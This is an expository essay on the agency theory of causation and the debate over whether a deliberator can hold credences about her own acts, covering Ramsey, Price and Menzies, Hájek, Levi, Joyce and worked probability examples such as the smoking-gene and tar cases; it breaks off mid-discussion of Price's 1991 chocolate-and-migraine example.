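# Credences about one's own acts and the agency theory of causation

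## What does the agency theory of causation claim?

According to the agency theory of causation, A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. Its defenders hold that people get their ideas of cause and effect from acting on the world, and could not have got them from observation alone. A barometer illustrates the motivation for this view. Rain often follows a drop in the needle, so a low needle is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down is not an effective way to bring about rain.

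Suppose a woman keeps a weather diary for 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. The barometer falls on 25 days, and rain follows on 20 of them. Her credence in rain, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, might be 0.3 for a day about which she knows nothing else. When she learns that the barometer has fallen, she should raise her credence to 20/25, or 0.8, which is the conditional probability of rain given a fall of the barometer. On the other 75 days it rained only 10 times, a rate of about 0.13, so rain is correlated with a falling barometer.

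A drop in atmospheric pressure moves a barometer's needle and also condenses the water vapour that comes down as rain. The drop is a common cause, a factor that produces two others and so correlates them, though neither affects the other. The philosopher David Papineau (1978) used the case against a tradition, going back to David Hume, in which a cause is roughly an event that another event regularly follows in the right conditions. If nobody has fiddled with the barometer and the air holds enough vapour, the needle's fall is part of a sufficient condition for rain, so by the tradition's own test it causes the rain. Any common cause with two effects, one after the other, will likewise make the earlier effect look like a cause of the later one.

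We seem to be missing an idea of what would happen if someone moved the needle. If the diarist had jammed it down this morning, the weather would have been the same. A statement like this, about how things would have gone if something had been different, is called a counterfactual. Deliberation (working out what to do) depends on counterfactuals, because a person has to compare what would happen if she took each of the actions open to her.

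### Two claims

Evidence about a person plays a different role for her when she is deciding than it does for an onlooker. In *The practical arrow*, the philosopher Huw Price gives the example of a woman in Berlin choosing a doughnut. If people who grew up in the city tend to prefer one kind, an onlooker can take her choosing that kind as a sign that she grew up there. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she grew up.

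Agency theorists claim first that a deliberator must set aside evidence about her own act, including what the act would reveal about its causes. On a strong form of this claim, the crowding-out thesis, she cannot even hold a credence about which option she will take while she is still choosing. Their second claim is that causal and counterfactual thinking rests on setting this evidence aside. Once the deliberator has done so, she disregards some connections between her act and other events (the doughnut and the childhood) and keeps others (the doughnut and the sugar on her fingers). Price (1992) combined the two claims in *The Direction of Causation* by saying that agents take their actions to be statistically independent of everything except what they come to call their effects. The words "come to call" express the second claim, that people use "effect" as a name for whatever still depends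 on the act, rather than first finding out which things are effects and then attending to those.

The first claim could be true and the second false. Good deliberation may require ignoring what one's act would reveal, even if the idea of a cause comes from somewhere else. Similarly, a juror must set aside what she read about the defendant in the newspaper, but this doesn't mean that the idea of guilt comes from the rules of evidence.

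Michael Dummett offered one such source in a 1964 paper, which Price discusses. Dummett imagined intelligent trees that observe the world and talk to one another but cannot intervene in anything. He was inclined to think that they could have some concept of cause, tied to explanation, and could discover which way causation runs. In a world that ran backwards by human standards, a sapling would shrink to a pip, an apple would form around the pip, and the apple would roll along the ground and leap up to a bough. Nothing at the moment the apple started rolling would explain why it rolled just then or in that direction, so the trees would do better to explain events by what came after them. Dummett thought this concept would fall short of the full human one, and he held that people could arrive at causal beliefs only by starting from their own voluntary acts. Still, the trees have no options,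 and so no evidence about their own choices to set aside. If they can have even a thin notion of cause, not all causal thinking depends on setting such evidence aside.

In *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?*, Papineau explains agency by the direction of causation, whereas Price begins with agency. Papineau grounds that direction in the fork asymmetry, a statistical pattern in which the joint effects of one cause tend to go together (as the needle and the rain do), while the separate causes of one effect usually do not. A follower of Papineau could accept everything agency theorists say about deliberation and regard it as sensible conduct in a world where causation already has a direction. So even a good argument about what a deliberator has to ignore will not establish the second claim without a further argument about whether agency or causal direction comes first.

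(The second claim is also less demanding than the first in one respect. It needs people to set the evidence aside when they deliberate. It does not need them to be incapable of doing otherwise.)

### Ramsey's remark

Both claims go back to a few paragraphs by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Bertrand Russell had argued in a 1913 essay that advanced physics had no use for causes, and that the past seems fixed and the future open because people remember the past and not the future. Price, in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, thinks Russell was right to explain this difference by a fact about people but wrong to choose memory. People remember rather little of the past, and they know some things about the future, such as the date of the next eclipse, by other means.

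Ramsey (1931), in *General Propositions and Causality*, looked to choice instead. Most of the paper, drafted in September 1929, is about general statements such as "arsenic is poisonous". Ramsey took these to be rules for forming expectations rather than descriptions of fact. He imagined a man who doesn't eat a cake because he thinks it will upset him, while others think he is mistaken. Afterwards everybody agrees that he did not eat the cake and was not ill, but they still disagree about what would have happened if he had eaten it. Ramsey explained that they disagree because they apply different rules to such cases.

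When people deliberate, Ramsey went on, they often have a degree of belief in some result given an act. They can have it without any definite degree of belief that they will perform the act, because the act is something they can make true or false, not an "intellectual problem" for them. In a note he allowed an exception, that a person can wonder about her own future conduct ("Shall I be able to keep it up?"), but only by "dissociating one's future self", or viewing her later self much as she would view somebody else.

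He then asked what people mean when they say that the future is due to the present and the past is not. He felt that simply defining a cause as the earlier of two events missed the point. Ramsey also thought that people know the difference they have in mind *a priori*, without having to investigate, so it could not be a physical difference between the two directions of time. The second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder tends to grow, describes such a difference, but physicists learned it from experience. Nor can the difference be that present events have no bearing on the probability of past ones, since a low needle now makes a fall in pressure an hour ago more likely.

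Ramsey held the narrower view that any present volition of a person's own is irrelevant, for her, to any past event. To someone else, or to herself at a later time, the same volition can be a sign of the past. He thought the general difference between cause and effect arises from this situation, since a deliberator starts with her act and traces its consequences forward. "In a sense my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency," he wrote, meaning that in her calculation the alternatives branch only from her own act. She treats other people's acts as causes and effects like any others, and concludes by analogy with her own case that other people cannot change the past either.

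Price ranks the passage among the most insightful in all of philosophy, but he admits that, apart from the hint about contingency, Ramsey never says why a volition should be irrelevant to the past for the person whose volition it is. This is a serious gap, because volitions have causes, people often know a fair amount about what moves them, and it is not obvious why that knowledge should count for nothing at the moment of choice. Ramsey's second claim depends on this first one, but he left it to others to argue for the first.

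### From handles to agent probabilities

The next few writers to connect causation with action do not seem to have known that Ramsey had already done so. R. G. Collingwood, in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), separated three senses of "cause". According to *Causal Interactionism* (Van Aken 2018), one belongs to historical enquiry, one to practical sciences such as medicine and engineering, and one to theory, where causes are supposed to be powers that exist in nature whether or not there are any people. Collingwood rejected the theoretical sense as nonsensical. In the practical sense, a cause is a kind of handle, something a person can use to produce or prevent something else, as a sailor can prevent scurvy by taking vitamin C. He added that causes of this kind are relative to an agent, since somebody has to be able to use them.

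Douglas Gasking compared causal statements to recipes in 1955. On his view, "A causes B" means that people can produce B by producing A. This gives causation a direction even when cause and effect are simultaneous. An iron bar is hot and glows at the same time, but a smith can make it glow by heating it and cannot heat it by making it glow. In the 1970s, G. H. von Wright examined action itself. Someone who opens a window assumes that it would have stayed shut if she had left it alone, so her understanding of what she did already includes a counterfactual.

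Neither Collingwood nor these two successors had Ramsey's idea that a credence should differ depending on whether the person who holds it is watching or choosing, and they may not have felt a need for it. In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) doubts that such theories began mainly as repairs to the Humean tradition. Their proponents were impressed by how people ordinarily talk about causes and how scientists experiment, while Hume's followers had pictured the believer in causes as a spectator. Handling cases like the barometer became a further test of these theories only as such cases came to trouble everyone.

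Nancy Cartwright sharpened the test in 1979 with a letter from an insurance company, which conceded that buying its life insurance was not a way to live longer. As Price reports her argument, the difference between effective and ineffective strategies is perfectly objective and correlations cannot ground it, so there must be causal laws over and above the correlations. An agency theorist agrees that causal talk and effective strategies are connected, but takes the strategies as the starting point.

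By then philosophers had also divided over how probabilities should guide a choice. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had performed them. Causal decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes they are expected to bring about, and gives no weight to what an act merely indicates. The standard objection to evidential decision theory is that it seems to recommend producing mere signs of things one wants, such as a low barometer reading in a drought.

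Price (1991), in *Agency and probabilistic causality*, argued that the evidential rule has a good defence, and that the same defence helps anyone who wants to explain causation in terms of probability. Roughly, the defence might be that a woman who pushes the barometer's needle down knows why it is down, so for her the low reading is no longer evidence of low pressure, and its misleading correlation with rain disappears. If that holds generally, a theorist can tell causes from mere signs by using the probabilities of the person who acts.

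Two years later, Price and Peter Menzies gave the agency theory its name and its best-known form in *Causation as a Secondary Quality*. The theory relies on agent probabilities, which an agent assigns to outcomes on the supposition that her act is her own free act with no prior causes. Price and Menzies compared causation to colour. On one familiar account, an object is red if and only if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions, so the concept of red involves a human response. They said the concept of a cause involves human action in the same way.

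The definition looks circular, because "bringing about" is already a causal phrase. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) sets out the reply that he and Menzies gave. People learn from an early age what it is to bring something about by doing one thing and thereby achieving another, just as a child learns what "looks red" means from samples, without a definition. Price thinks this explains how people acquire the concept. He concedes that it would not satisfy anyone asking what a world must contain for there to be causation in it, because agency is itself a case of causation and so cannot be what causation consists of.

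He now prefers to give up the definition and ask instead why creatures in the human situation come to think in causal terms at all. To answer this, a theorist may describe those creatures in causal language, as long as the creatures did not need that language themselves to start thinking causally. This change makes the theory more modest. Explaining how people came by the idea of a cause does not by itself rule out that the idea fits something that existed before them, and a realist such as Cartwright could accept much of the theory.

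## In what sense must a deliberator set aside credences about her own act?

Ramsey never said why a person should regard her choice as irrelevant to what happened before it. The crowding-out thesis would give a reason. Act credences are credences about which of one's present options one will take. If the woman in Berlin has none while she deliberates, then she has no credence that she will choose the jam doughnut, so there is no such credence for facts about her childhood to raise or lower.

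Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine. Her husband is 70% confident that she will have the red, and this morning she would have said the same. According to the thesis, she cannot rationally hold any credence about which wine she will have while she is choosing. Wolfgang Spohn defended a version of this in 1977, and thought that almost anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's own control. Isaac Levi defended it against Wlodek Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), and Price has also argued for it. Other critics include the decision theorist James Joyce and Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

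Hájek renamed it the DARC thesis, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", because a person can have credences without making a prediction. For example, she can give each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million chance of winning without predicting which will win. Katia Vavova's reply to Hájek, *Deliberation and prediction*, takes the R to stand for "Rational", but "Reflexive" is more accurate because the thesis does not apply to a person's credences about other people's choices.

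Spohn and Levi both argued that the odds at which a person would bet normally reveal her credence, but that someone who is offered a bet on her own choice can make sure of winning it, so her willingness to bet reveals only what she wants. Rabinowicz answered that this argument shows only that credences and betting rates sometimes differ. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake and his confidence would drop, but that doesn't mean he had no credence before anyone offered him the bet.

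### Marple in the garden

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) look for what is right in the crowding-out thesis, starting with Hájek's complaint that it leaves gaps in a person's credences. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person revises her credences by conditionalization: when she learns some evidence, she adopts the credence she already had given that evidence, as the weather diarist did with the barometer. On the crowding-out thesis, the diner's credence in red wine changes twice without conditionalization. It vanishes when she starts to deliberate and returns, close to 0 or 1, when she has decided.

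Liu and Price reply that gaps in credence appear wherever updating takes time. Their detective, Marple, is 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, which she can see is relevant, and she spends the afternoon thinking about it. A constable who reported that afternoon that she was still 75% confident would be misleading, but neither he nor Marple has a new figure to give. An airport arrivals board has the same kind of gap while its flaps are turning. Liu and Price think that if a formal model of belief has no room for such gaps, the fault is in the model.

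Hájek also objects that the thesis violates the Reflection Principle, by which a person's credence now should equal the credence she expects to have later. In the morning the diner has a credence of ½ that she will choose red wine, and she knows that she will be deliberating at seven. If she will have no credence at seven, she has no later credence to expect, so by the principle she should have none now. Marple faces the same problem if she knows before lunch that new evidence is coming and that she will need the afternoon to think it over. Liu and Price conclude that nobody should read the principle so literally. This seems fair, because the principle suits a thinker who updates instantly, and such a thinker would not have to deliberate either.

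If a deliberator has no credences about her own acts, she must also lack credences about some other events. Hájek imagines that he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have a credence that she will worry, because the two would have to be equal. A looser connection has the same effect. Suppose she has a 0.9 chance of worrying if he goes to Iraq and a 0.2 chance if he goes to Italy, and let p be his credence that he will choose Iraq. His credence that she will worry is then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.7p, so having that credence would commit him to a value for p.

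Liu and Price accept this and point out that Marple, too, must suspend her opinion on whether the butler will strike again. But Marple will make up her mind the same day, and some decisions take months. Hájek describes somebody torn between jobs at two universities when one of the deans raises the salary by $10,000. It is natural to say that she has become more likely to take that job, although she is still deciding. If she has no credence about where she will work next year, she presumably has none about where she will live or whom she will see every day, and this could go on for months. The comparison with Marple is therefore less reassuring about long gaps in credence than about short ones.

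Marple might also keep the 75% in mind all afternoon as a record of what she used to think. Liu and Price allow this, and they think it is largely a matter of words whether to call such a record a credence. So Marple's case shows that gaps in credence need not be disastrous, but not that deliberation has to produce them.

### Two random choosers

Liu and Price imagine two machines that choose at random. Partial Dice Head has a coin inside it, and moves left on heads and right on tails. It can toss the coin and think at the same time, so while the coin is in the air it can have a credence of ½ that it is about to move left. Total Dice Head unplugs its central processor and tosses that instead of a coin, and a subsidiary module plugs the processor back in afterwards. During the toss the machine has no credence about the result, because the processor, which weighs its evidence, is offline.

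If choosing takes up all of a person's attention, people are like Total Dice Head and the crowding-out thesis is true of them, but only because of how people happen to be built. The thesis would not be true of someone who could choose and have credences about her choice at the same time, or who carried a phone that forecast her choices as she made them. Introspection also doesn't suggest that, for most people, choosing takes up all their attention. A diner can think "I usually have the red" while looking at the wine list.

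### Transparency

Liu and Price find a deeper reason in the work of Richard Moran. If you ask a woman whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she consults her memory, but if you ask whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window. She answers the question about her own mind by answering one about the weather. Philosophers call this feature of first-person thought transparency.

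Moran explains this by distinguishing two kinds of enquiry. In a theoretical enquiry, a person gathers evidence about her state of mind, much as she might about a stranger's, and ends with a true description of it. In a deliberative enquiry, she makes up her mind. Moran thinks that a person who only ever did the first would have no beliefs of her own to describe. He extends the point to action, where a person normally answers the question "What am I going to do now?" by considering what to do, and so by thinking about what is good or feasible. She comes to know what she is going to do by deciding, though an onlooker might know the same fact in another way.

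Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. On his first morning the proprietor asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. If he says yes to toast today and doesn't eat it, she can still charge him. His answer about tomorrow commits him to nothing, and each morning for a week he says that he expects to order toast the next day and then doesn't. Finally she asks him, sarcastically, whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is still deciding, he can answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast.

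The sarcastic question could be odd for shallower reasons. Perhaps the guest can't think about two things at once, or perhaps his expectations shift so quickly while he is deciding that reporting them would be pointless. A phone that predicts his order might help with these difficulties. Liu and Price think that no device could remove the difficulty Moran describes, because the phone doesn't share responsibility for the order. Similarly, a spectator at a tennis match who guesses the electronic line judge's ruling is not umpiring, however often she guesses correctly. Liu and Price don't object to calling the guest and his phone a single agent, and they agree that the thesis fails for that agent.

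Liu and Price also use transparency to answer the objection that a deliberator has better evidence about herself than anyone else. The diner can feel herself leaning towards the red, and Hájek finds it odd that her husband is allowed a credence about her choice when she knows more and is not. Liu and Price reply that her real advantage is that she can find out what she will do by deciding, and that she does not treat her own leanings as data while she decides.

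Another of Hájek's cases concerns a woman who has studied a file on an unnamed agent. She knows the agent's options, tastes and habits, and has formed credences about what the agent will choose. When she discovers that she is the agent, those credences are supposed to disappear. Liu and Price first compare her to Marple, whose view of a man she once noticed in a hat shop becomes unsettled when she realises he is the butler. The comparison is weak, because Marple has learned something that bears on the man's guilt, whereas the woman already knew everything in the file. Liu and Price see this and appeal to transparency instead. Learning that she is the agent gives the woman a new way to find out what she will do, and while she uses it she does not rely on the file.

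I doubt that she loses her credence about her own act. She still remembers that the agent in the file has ordered red on nine evenings out of ten, and she has no reason to think the record inaccurate. But what she can properly do with that credence has changed.

Liu and Price rule out only a reflective, evidence-based credence about an act during deliberation about that same act. The husband may have his 70% credence, and the guest may forecast tomorrow's toast. A deliberator may keep a record of what she thought this morning. She may even have a credence about her act while she deliberates, as long as it comes from a decision she has partly made. The woman with two job offers may therefore grow more confident that she will take the better-paid post because the salary has given her a reason to take it, but not because of statistics on what people like her tend to do.

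Hájek had already offered a reply that applies even here, which is that a person can have a credence without attending to it, just as she doesn't attend to most of her beliefs at any moment. Moran described what happens when someone asks herself a question, but his account leaves open what credences she has when she doesn't. Liu and Price answer that a stored credence is irrelevant, because they deny only that it plays a part in the deliberation. But Spohn had denied that it makes sense to speak of credences about one's own acts at all. At a conference in 2015, Price suggested that these credences survive during deliberation but are muted, so that they do not guide the decision. Hájek rightly called this a retreat from the thesis.

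### Joyce, Levi and a quarrel about words

Joyce seems firmly opposed to the thesis, since he holds that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to free agency and that deliberation "mandates" prediction. But he also says that reasoning of the form "I am likely to A, so I should A" is always fallacious. Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that he and Levi hardly disagree.

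Joyce uses act credences to explain how deliberation leads to action, but not to calculate what an act is worth. As an option comes to look better, the deliberator grows more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Wishful thinking works similarly, but Joyce says that a belief about one's own decision, unlike a wishful one, tends to make itself true (an idea he takes from David Velleman), so it supplies its own evidence as it gets stronger. He infers that, while deliberating, a rational agent may ignore any other evidence about what she is likely to do. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis and restricts it to acts that she is deciding on now and that depend only on her decision.

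Levi would hardly deny that people form intentions while they deliberate, or that an intention can be half-formed, but he wouldn't call it a belief. Joyce does call it a belief, or partly one, but he agrees that it doesn't have to fit the earlier evidence as other beliefs do. Liu and Price find that little disagreement remains once each man's claims are put in the other's vocabulary. But they think Joyce states his thesis too weakly. He says that a deliberator *need* not fit her beliefs to the evidence, as if she had a choice. On their view, someone who is deliberating has stopped conducting that kind of enquiry.

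They also think Joyce owes an explanation of why it is fallacious to reason from "I am likely to" to "I should". A man might do something to prove his own prediction right, which would be a smug reason but hardly an absurd one. They again appeal to transparency. During deliberation, a person's confidence that she will do A comes from her reasons for doing A, so it can't also be one of those reasons. They accept, however, that her memory of having made a prediction could be a reason.

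"Always" is too strong, though. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) doubts that it is a fallacy to let prior beliefs about one's act affect the decision, even when the result is a failed prediction. Suppose the diner wants above all to surprise herself, and orders the white because she thinks she is likely to order the red. Liu and Price could point out that once she gives her prediction this weight, the red is no longer so likely, which undermines the prediction she was relying on. So the reasoning is unstable (Joyce later wrote about unstable decisions), but I can't find a mistake in it. Joyce's principle looks safe in the ordinary case, where the diner cares about the wine and not about whether anyone could have predicted her choice.

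Levi's and Joyce's own statements suggest that much of the quarrel with Levi is about words. Levi writes that a deliberator could have credences about her own acts, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" as far as her deliberation goes. He doesn't say they are incoherent. Joyce also calls them a kind of epiphenomenon in decision theory, one that does no real explanatory work but is tied to things that do.

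Still, Levi has an argument that doesn't depend on what anyone calls a belief. Suppose act credences determined what a gamble is worth, as credences usually do. A woman who prefers option *a* to option *b* would then pay anything up to the full prize for a bet that she will choose *a*, since she can choose it and collect. By that measure she is certain that she will choose *a*. But Levi holds that something is an option for her only if her beliefs leave open that she will do it. So *b* is not an option, and there is no option left for the rules of rational choice to rule out.

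Hájek finds several faults in this. I think the most important is that a woman can be sure she will choose rationally before she knows which choice is the rational one. She deliberates to find out. Levi might say that he has in mind an ideal agent who sees the best option immediately, but such an agent never deliberates, so there is no deliberation to crowd out her credences about her own act.

Levi and Joyce also disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. The usual description gives the probability of each choice given each forecast. To work out how likely each forecast is given her choice, the agent also needs an unconditional credence in each forecast. Together, these fix her credences about her own act, by the same arithmetic as in the case of the worried wife. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper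 decision problem. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, starts from the premise that deliberators are free to believe what they want about their own acts, and concludes that Newcomb problems are counterexamples to evidential decision theory. These opposing conclusions suggest that Levi and Joyce disagree about more than how to use the word "belief".

Levi also rejects Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns a probability to every proposition, including propositions about what the agent will do. He objects too to models in game theory that assume all the players share the same prior probabilities, including probabilities for their own moves. Hájek counts such models as evidence for act credences. In Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, for example, the agent begins with credences over her options, works out what each option is worth, raises her credence in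 the better ones, and repeats this until her credence in one of them is near 1.

I think Liu and Price are right about what happens in a deliberator's head but conclude too quickly what a theory of decision may contain. A theory can do without act credences at some points where it seems to need them. The usual formula defines the probability of S given A as P(S and A)/P(A), which has no value if P(A) has none. But Ramsey did without a credence in the act, and Hájek, who opposes the thesis, has long argued that conditional probability should not depend on that formula. An agent could then compare her options by what she expects given each, which is the kind of theory Levi accepts. Whether act credences may enter a theory anywhere else remains open, and better definitions won't settle it.

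### Resolutions that are hard to keep

Vavova thinks that wine is the wrong sort of example. Following Berislav Marušić, she considers somebody who is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will keep this one would go against her evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. People make such resolutions all the time, when they marry or give up smoking, and they can't all be irrational or insincere. Vavova adds a case with more at stake, in which a woman considering a career in philosophy knows how many women leave it. It doesn't help this woman to be told only that deliberation is compatible with prediction.

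Vavova then changes the example so that the runner reliably keeps her resolutions but can enter the race only by winning a place in a lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both cases. Vavova argues that the runner should not treat them alike, because it is up to her whether she keeps training but not whether she wins the lottery. If she bets against herself in both cases, she treats something under her control as though it weren't, and this could make her fail.

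For Vavova, deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. The 30% still matters as a measure of how hard the training will be. Similarly, a smoker who knows how few people manage to quit can avoid trying in a stressful month and get help. The deliberator therefore has some attitude to the figure, which is how Vavova hopes to avoid gaps.

Vavova sketches two accounts of what attitude the runner should take toward her own success, but doesn't claim to have worked out either. The runner might accept that her objective chance of success is 30% and still be more confident than that, because the matter is up to her. This would violate the Principal Principle, the rule that one's credence should match the objective chance when one knows it. Alternatively, she might regard her track record as weaker evidence about whether she will succeed than a lottery's odds are about who will win.

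I don't find the first answer persuasive. Her past resolutions were also up to her, and she kept three out of ten. If being up to her made success more likely than the record suggests, the record should already have been better. The second answer is stronger, because a few past resolutions are a small and mixed sample, while a lottery's odds are exact. But an onlooker should discount the record for the same reason. The smoker's case better shows what is special about deliberation. She can accept the statistics and ask what would put her among the people who succeed, but she can't learn from them whether quitting is worth the trouble.

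### One person, two questions

Many defenders of the thesis say that a person takes an outside standpoint on herself when she predicts and an inside one when she decides. She cannot take both at once, just as she cannot see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck and as a rabbit at the same moment. Pamela Hieronymi rejects this picture in *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society. She distinguishes two questions instead, whether you *will* do something and *whether to* do it. Evidence bears on whether you will lose a tennis match, and you could ask the same about anyone. But you can ask whether to lose only for yourself, and reasons for losing bear on that question.

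Answering one question never answers the other. In one of her examples, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that at lunchtime they will make you go for a walk. You believe them, but to walk intentionally you must still decide to walk, and you will do it for reasons such as the sunshine. But the prediction can affect your decision. You might set off early to avoid waiting around, just as a player who expects to lose might throw the match to save her strength.

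Most writers on this subject discuss people who predict that they will do something they shouldn't, but Hieronymi considers people who predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. For example, a woman might be considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgement and admits that she knows she will. But the decision is complicated, and she hasn't made it or yet come to see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to set the prediction aside, and if anything she becomes surer that her friend knows her well.

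Hieronymi holds that the woman can regard the adoption as both certain and open, because "open" need mean only that the outcome depends on her decision. Someone with a 30% risk of an illness that nothing can prevent faces an uncertain future that doesn't depend on what she decides, so she should plan around it. The adoption depends entirely on the woman's decision, and she can be certain of it because she is certain how she will decide.

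This example counts against Liu and Price. The woman's confidence rests on testimony, so it is evidence-based, and she has it while she deliberates about the very act it concerns. She also has it consciously in mind, since she says it aloud, and Hieronymi adds that she might even do a little planning based on it. Liu and Price could reply that she holds it only between bouts of deliberation. But then their thesis would apply only to moments of actual weighing, and we would learn little from it about someone who spends six months making up her mind. The evidential autonomy thesis fares better, because her friend's confidence gives her no reason to choose the act, and she could decide against it if she found that the reasons went the other way.

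Agency theorists can accept this result because they don't need the crowding-out thesis. But a forecast of one's own act can still cause a problem for their theory. Suppose the woman in Berlin, who has forgotten where she grew up, has a credence of 0.5 that it was Berlin. Suppose also that 80% of people from Berlin choose the jam doughnut and 40% of other people do. If she applies these figures to herself, her credence that she will choose jam is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. If she supposes that she does choose it, her credence that she grew up in Berlin rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

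Hájek notes this symmetry in a comment on Ramsey, where he says that if her choice is irrelevant to her past, her past must be irrelevant to her choice. Her choice is uninformative about a past fact only if she is already certain of that fact, as the other woman is certain of what her friend said. So if people can forecast their own acts while they deliberate, an agency theorist has to explain what entitles the woman in Berlin to ignore the 0.67 when she decides which doughnut to have. Moran's account of where a deliberator directs her attention does not by itself explain this.

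## How does an agent probability separate causes from correlations?

The woman in Berlin can assign two different probabilities to having grown up in the city. If she learns that she has chosen jam, her credence that she grew up there should rise to about 0.67. Menzies and Price would have her use a different figure, an agent probability, when she decides. They would ask her to suppose that she chooses jam freely and that nothing earlier led her to it. On that supposition, her choice is no evidence of where she grew up, so her credence stays at 0.5. It would also stay at 0.5 if she supposed that she freely chose something else.

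In the words that Menzies and Price use, the agent supposes that her act comes about "ab initio, as a free act" of her own (the Latin means "from the beginning"). An act A is an effective means of achieving an outcome B just in case B is more probable given A than given not-A, in agent probabilities:

P(B | A) > P(B | not-A)

Their definition of a cause uses "effective means" in this sense. It covers only distinct events, because buying two shoes guarantees buying one but doesn't cause it.

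Theorists who explained causation in terms of probability had long said that a cause makes its effect more likely. Menzies and Price kept this inequality and changed only how to work out the two probabilities.

### A gene for smoking

Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer. A fifth of the population carries it. Among carriers, 80% smoke and half get cancer, and among everybody else 20% smoke and a tenth get cancer. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. A town of 1,000 people would look like this:

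| | People | Cases of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Gene, smokes | 160 | 80 |
| Gene, doesn't smoke | 40 | 20 |
| No gene, smokes | 160 | 16 |
| No gene, doesn't smoke | 640 | 64 |

An epidemiologist who cannot test for the gene will find cancer in 96 of the 320 smokers (a rate of 0.30) and 84 of the 680 non-smokers (about 0.12). Smoking is good evidence of cancer in this town, because half of the smokers carry the gene and only about 6% of the non-smokers do.

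Now consider a woman in the town who is deciding whether to smoke and doesn't know whether she has the gene. To get the probability of cancer for a smoker, an onlooker takes the cancer rates with and without the gene and weights each by the chance that a smoker belongs to that group:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

When the woman supposes that she smokes ab initio, she keeps the two cancer rates and changes the weights. If nothing led to her act, the act can't be a sign of what led to it, so her chance of carrying the gene is still 0.2:

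0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

She gets the same answer when she supposes that she abstains. Smoking makes cancer no more probable, so it isn't an effective means of getting cancer, and it isn't a cause of it. (Judea Pearl's do-operator, a notation for setting a variable from outside, gives the same 0.18.)

Supposing an act ab initio therefore removes the evidence the act would give about its own origins but keeps its effects. If smoking did add 0.1 to the risk of cancer in both groups, the woman's agent probabilities of cancer would be 0.28 if she smoked and 0.18 if she didn't, so smoking would count as a cause. The epidemiologist would find rates of 0.40 among smokers and 0.12 among nonsmokers, and anyone who attributed the whole gap to smoking would overstate its harm by a factor of nearly three.

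The same test gives causation a direction, because a correlation can survive when somebody controls one variable but break down when somebody controls the other. Price suggests that if parents decide to raise a child in Berlin, the child may still reliably develop a craving for doughnuts later in life, in which case the childhood causes the craving. But if an experimenter induces the craving in an adult, it is no longer evidence that the adult grew up in Berlin.

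### The same figures with tar

The calculation was easy because we already knew that the gene came before the smoking. We can keep every number in the table but replace the gene with tar that smoking leaves in the lungs and that gives people cancer. Half of the smokers have the tar, and about 6% of the non-smokers have it from another source. The woman should now expect cancer with a probability of 0.30 if she smokes and 0.12 if she doesn't, because her smoking would produce the tar rather than reveal it. So smoking causes cancer in the town with the tar but not in the town with the gene, although an epidemiologist would record the same frequencies in both.

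A table of frequencies is therefore not enough to determine agent probabilities. Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) distinguishes laws of association, which give the frequency with which two qualities occur together, from causal laws. In her terms, the two towns have the same laws of association but different causal laws. An agency theorist has to explain how the towns differ for the woman who is deciding, without telling her in advance that the gene causes smoking and that smoking causes the tar.

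Earlier probabilistic theories faced the same difficulty. Their proponents usually dealt with a misleading correlation by holding other factors fixed. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking does not cause cancer, the correlation between smoking and cancer disappears when the theorist holds the gene fixed. But if smoking causes cancer through tar, the correlation also disappears when she holds the tar fixed. She has to hold fixed the causes of smoking and not its effects, so the theory relies on the distinction between cause and effect that it was supposed to explain.

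### How a motive can break a correlation

Price intended his 1991 defence of evidential decision theory to also remove spurious causes from probabilistic theories of causation, and he thought that even a realist about causation could use it. His example is Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors have discovered that a pre-migrainous state causes people to eat chocolate and later causes the migraine, and that chocolate itself doesn't cause migraine. Coco therefore has no reason to give up chocolate, but evidential decision theory seems to recommend that he does, because abstaining would be evidence that he isn't about to have a migraine.

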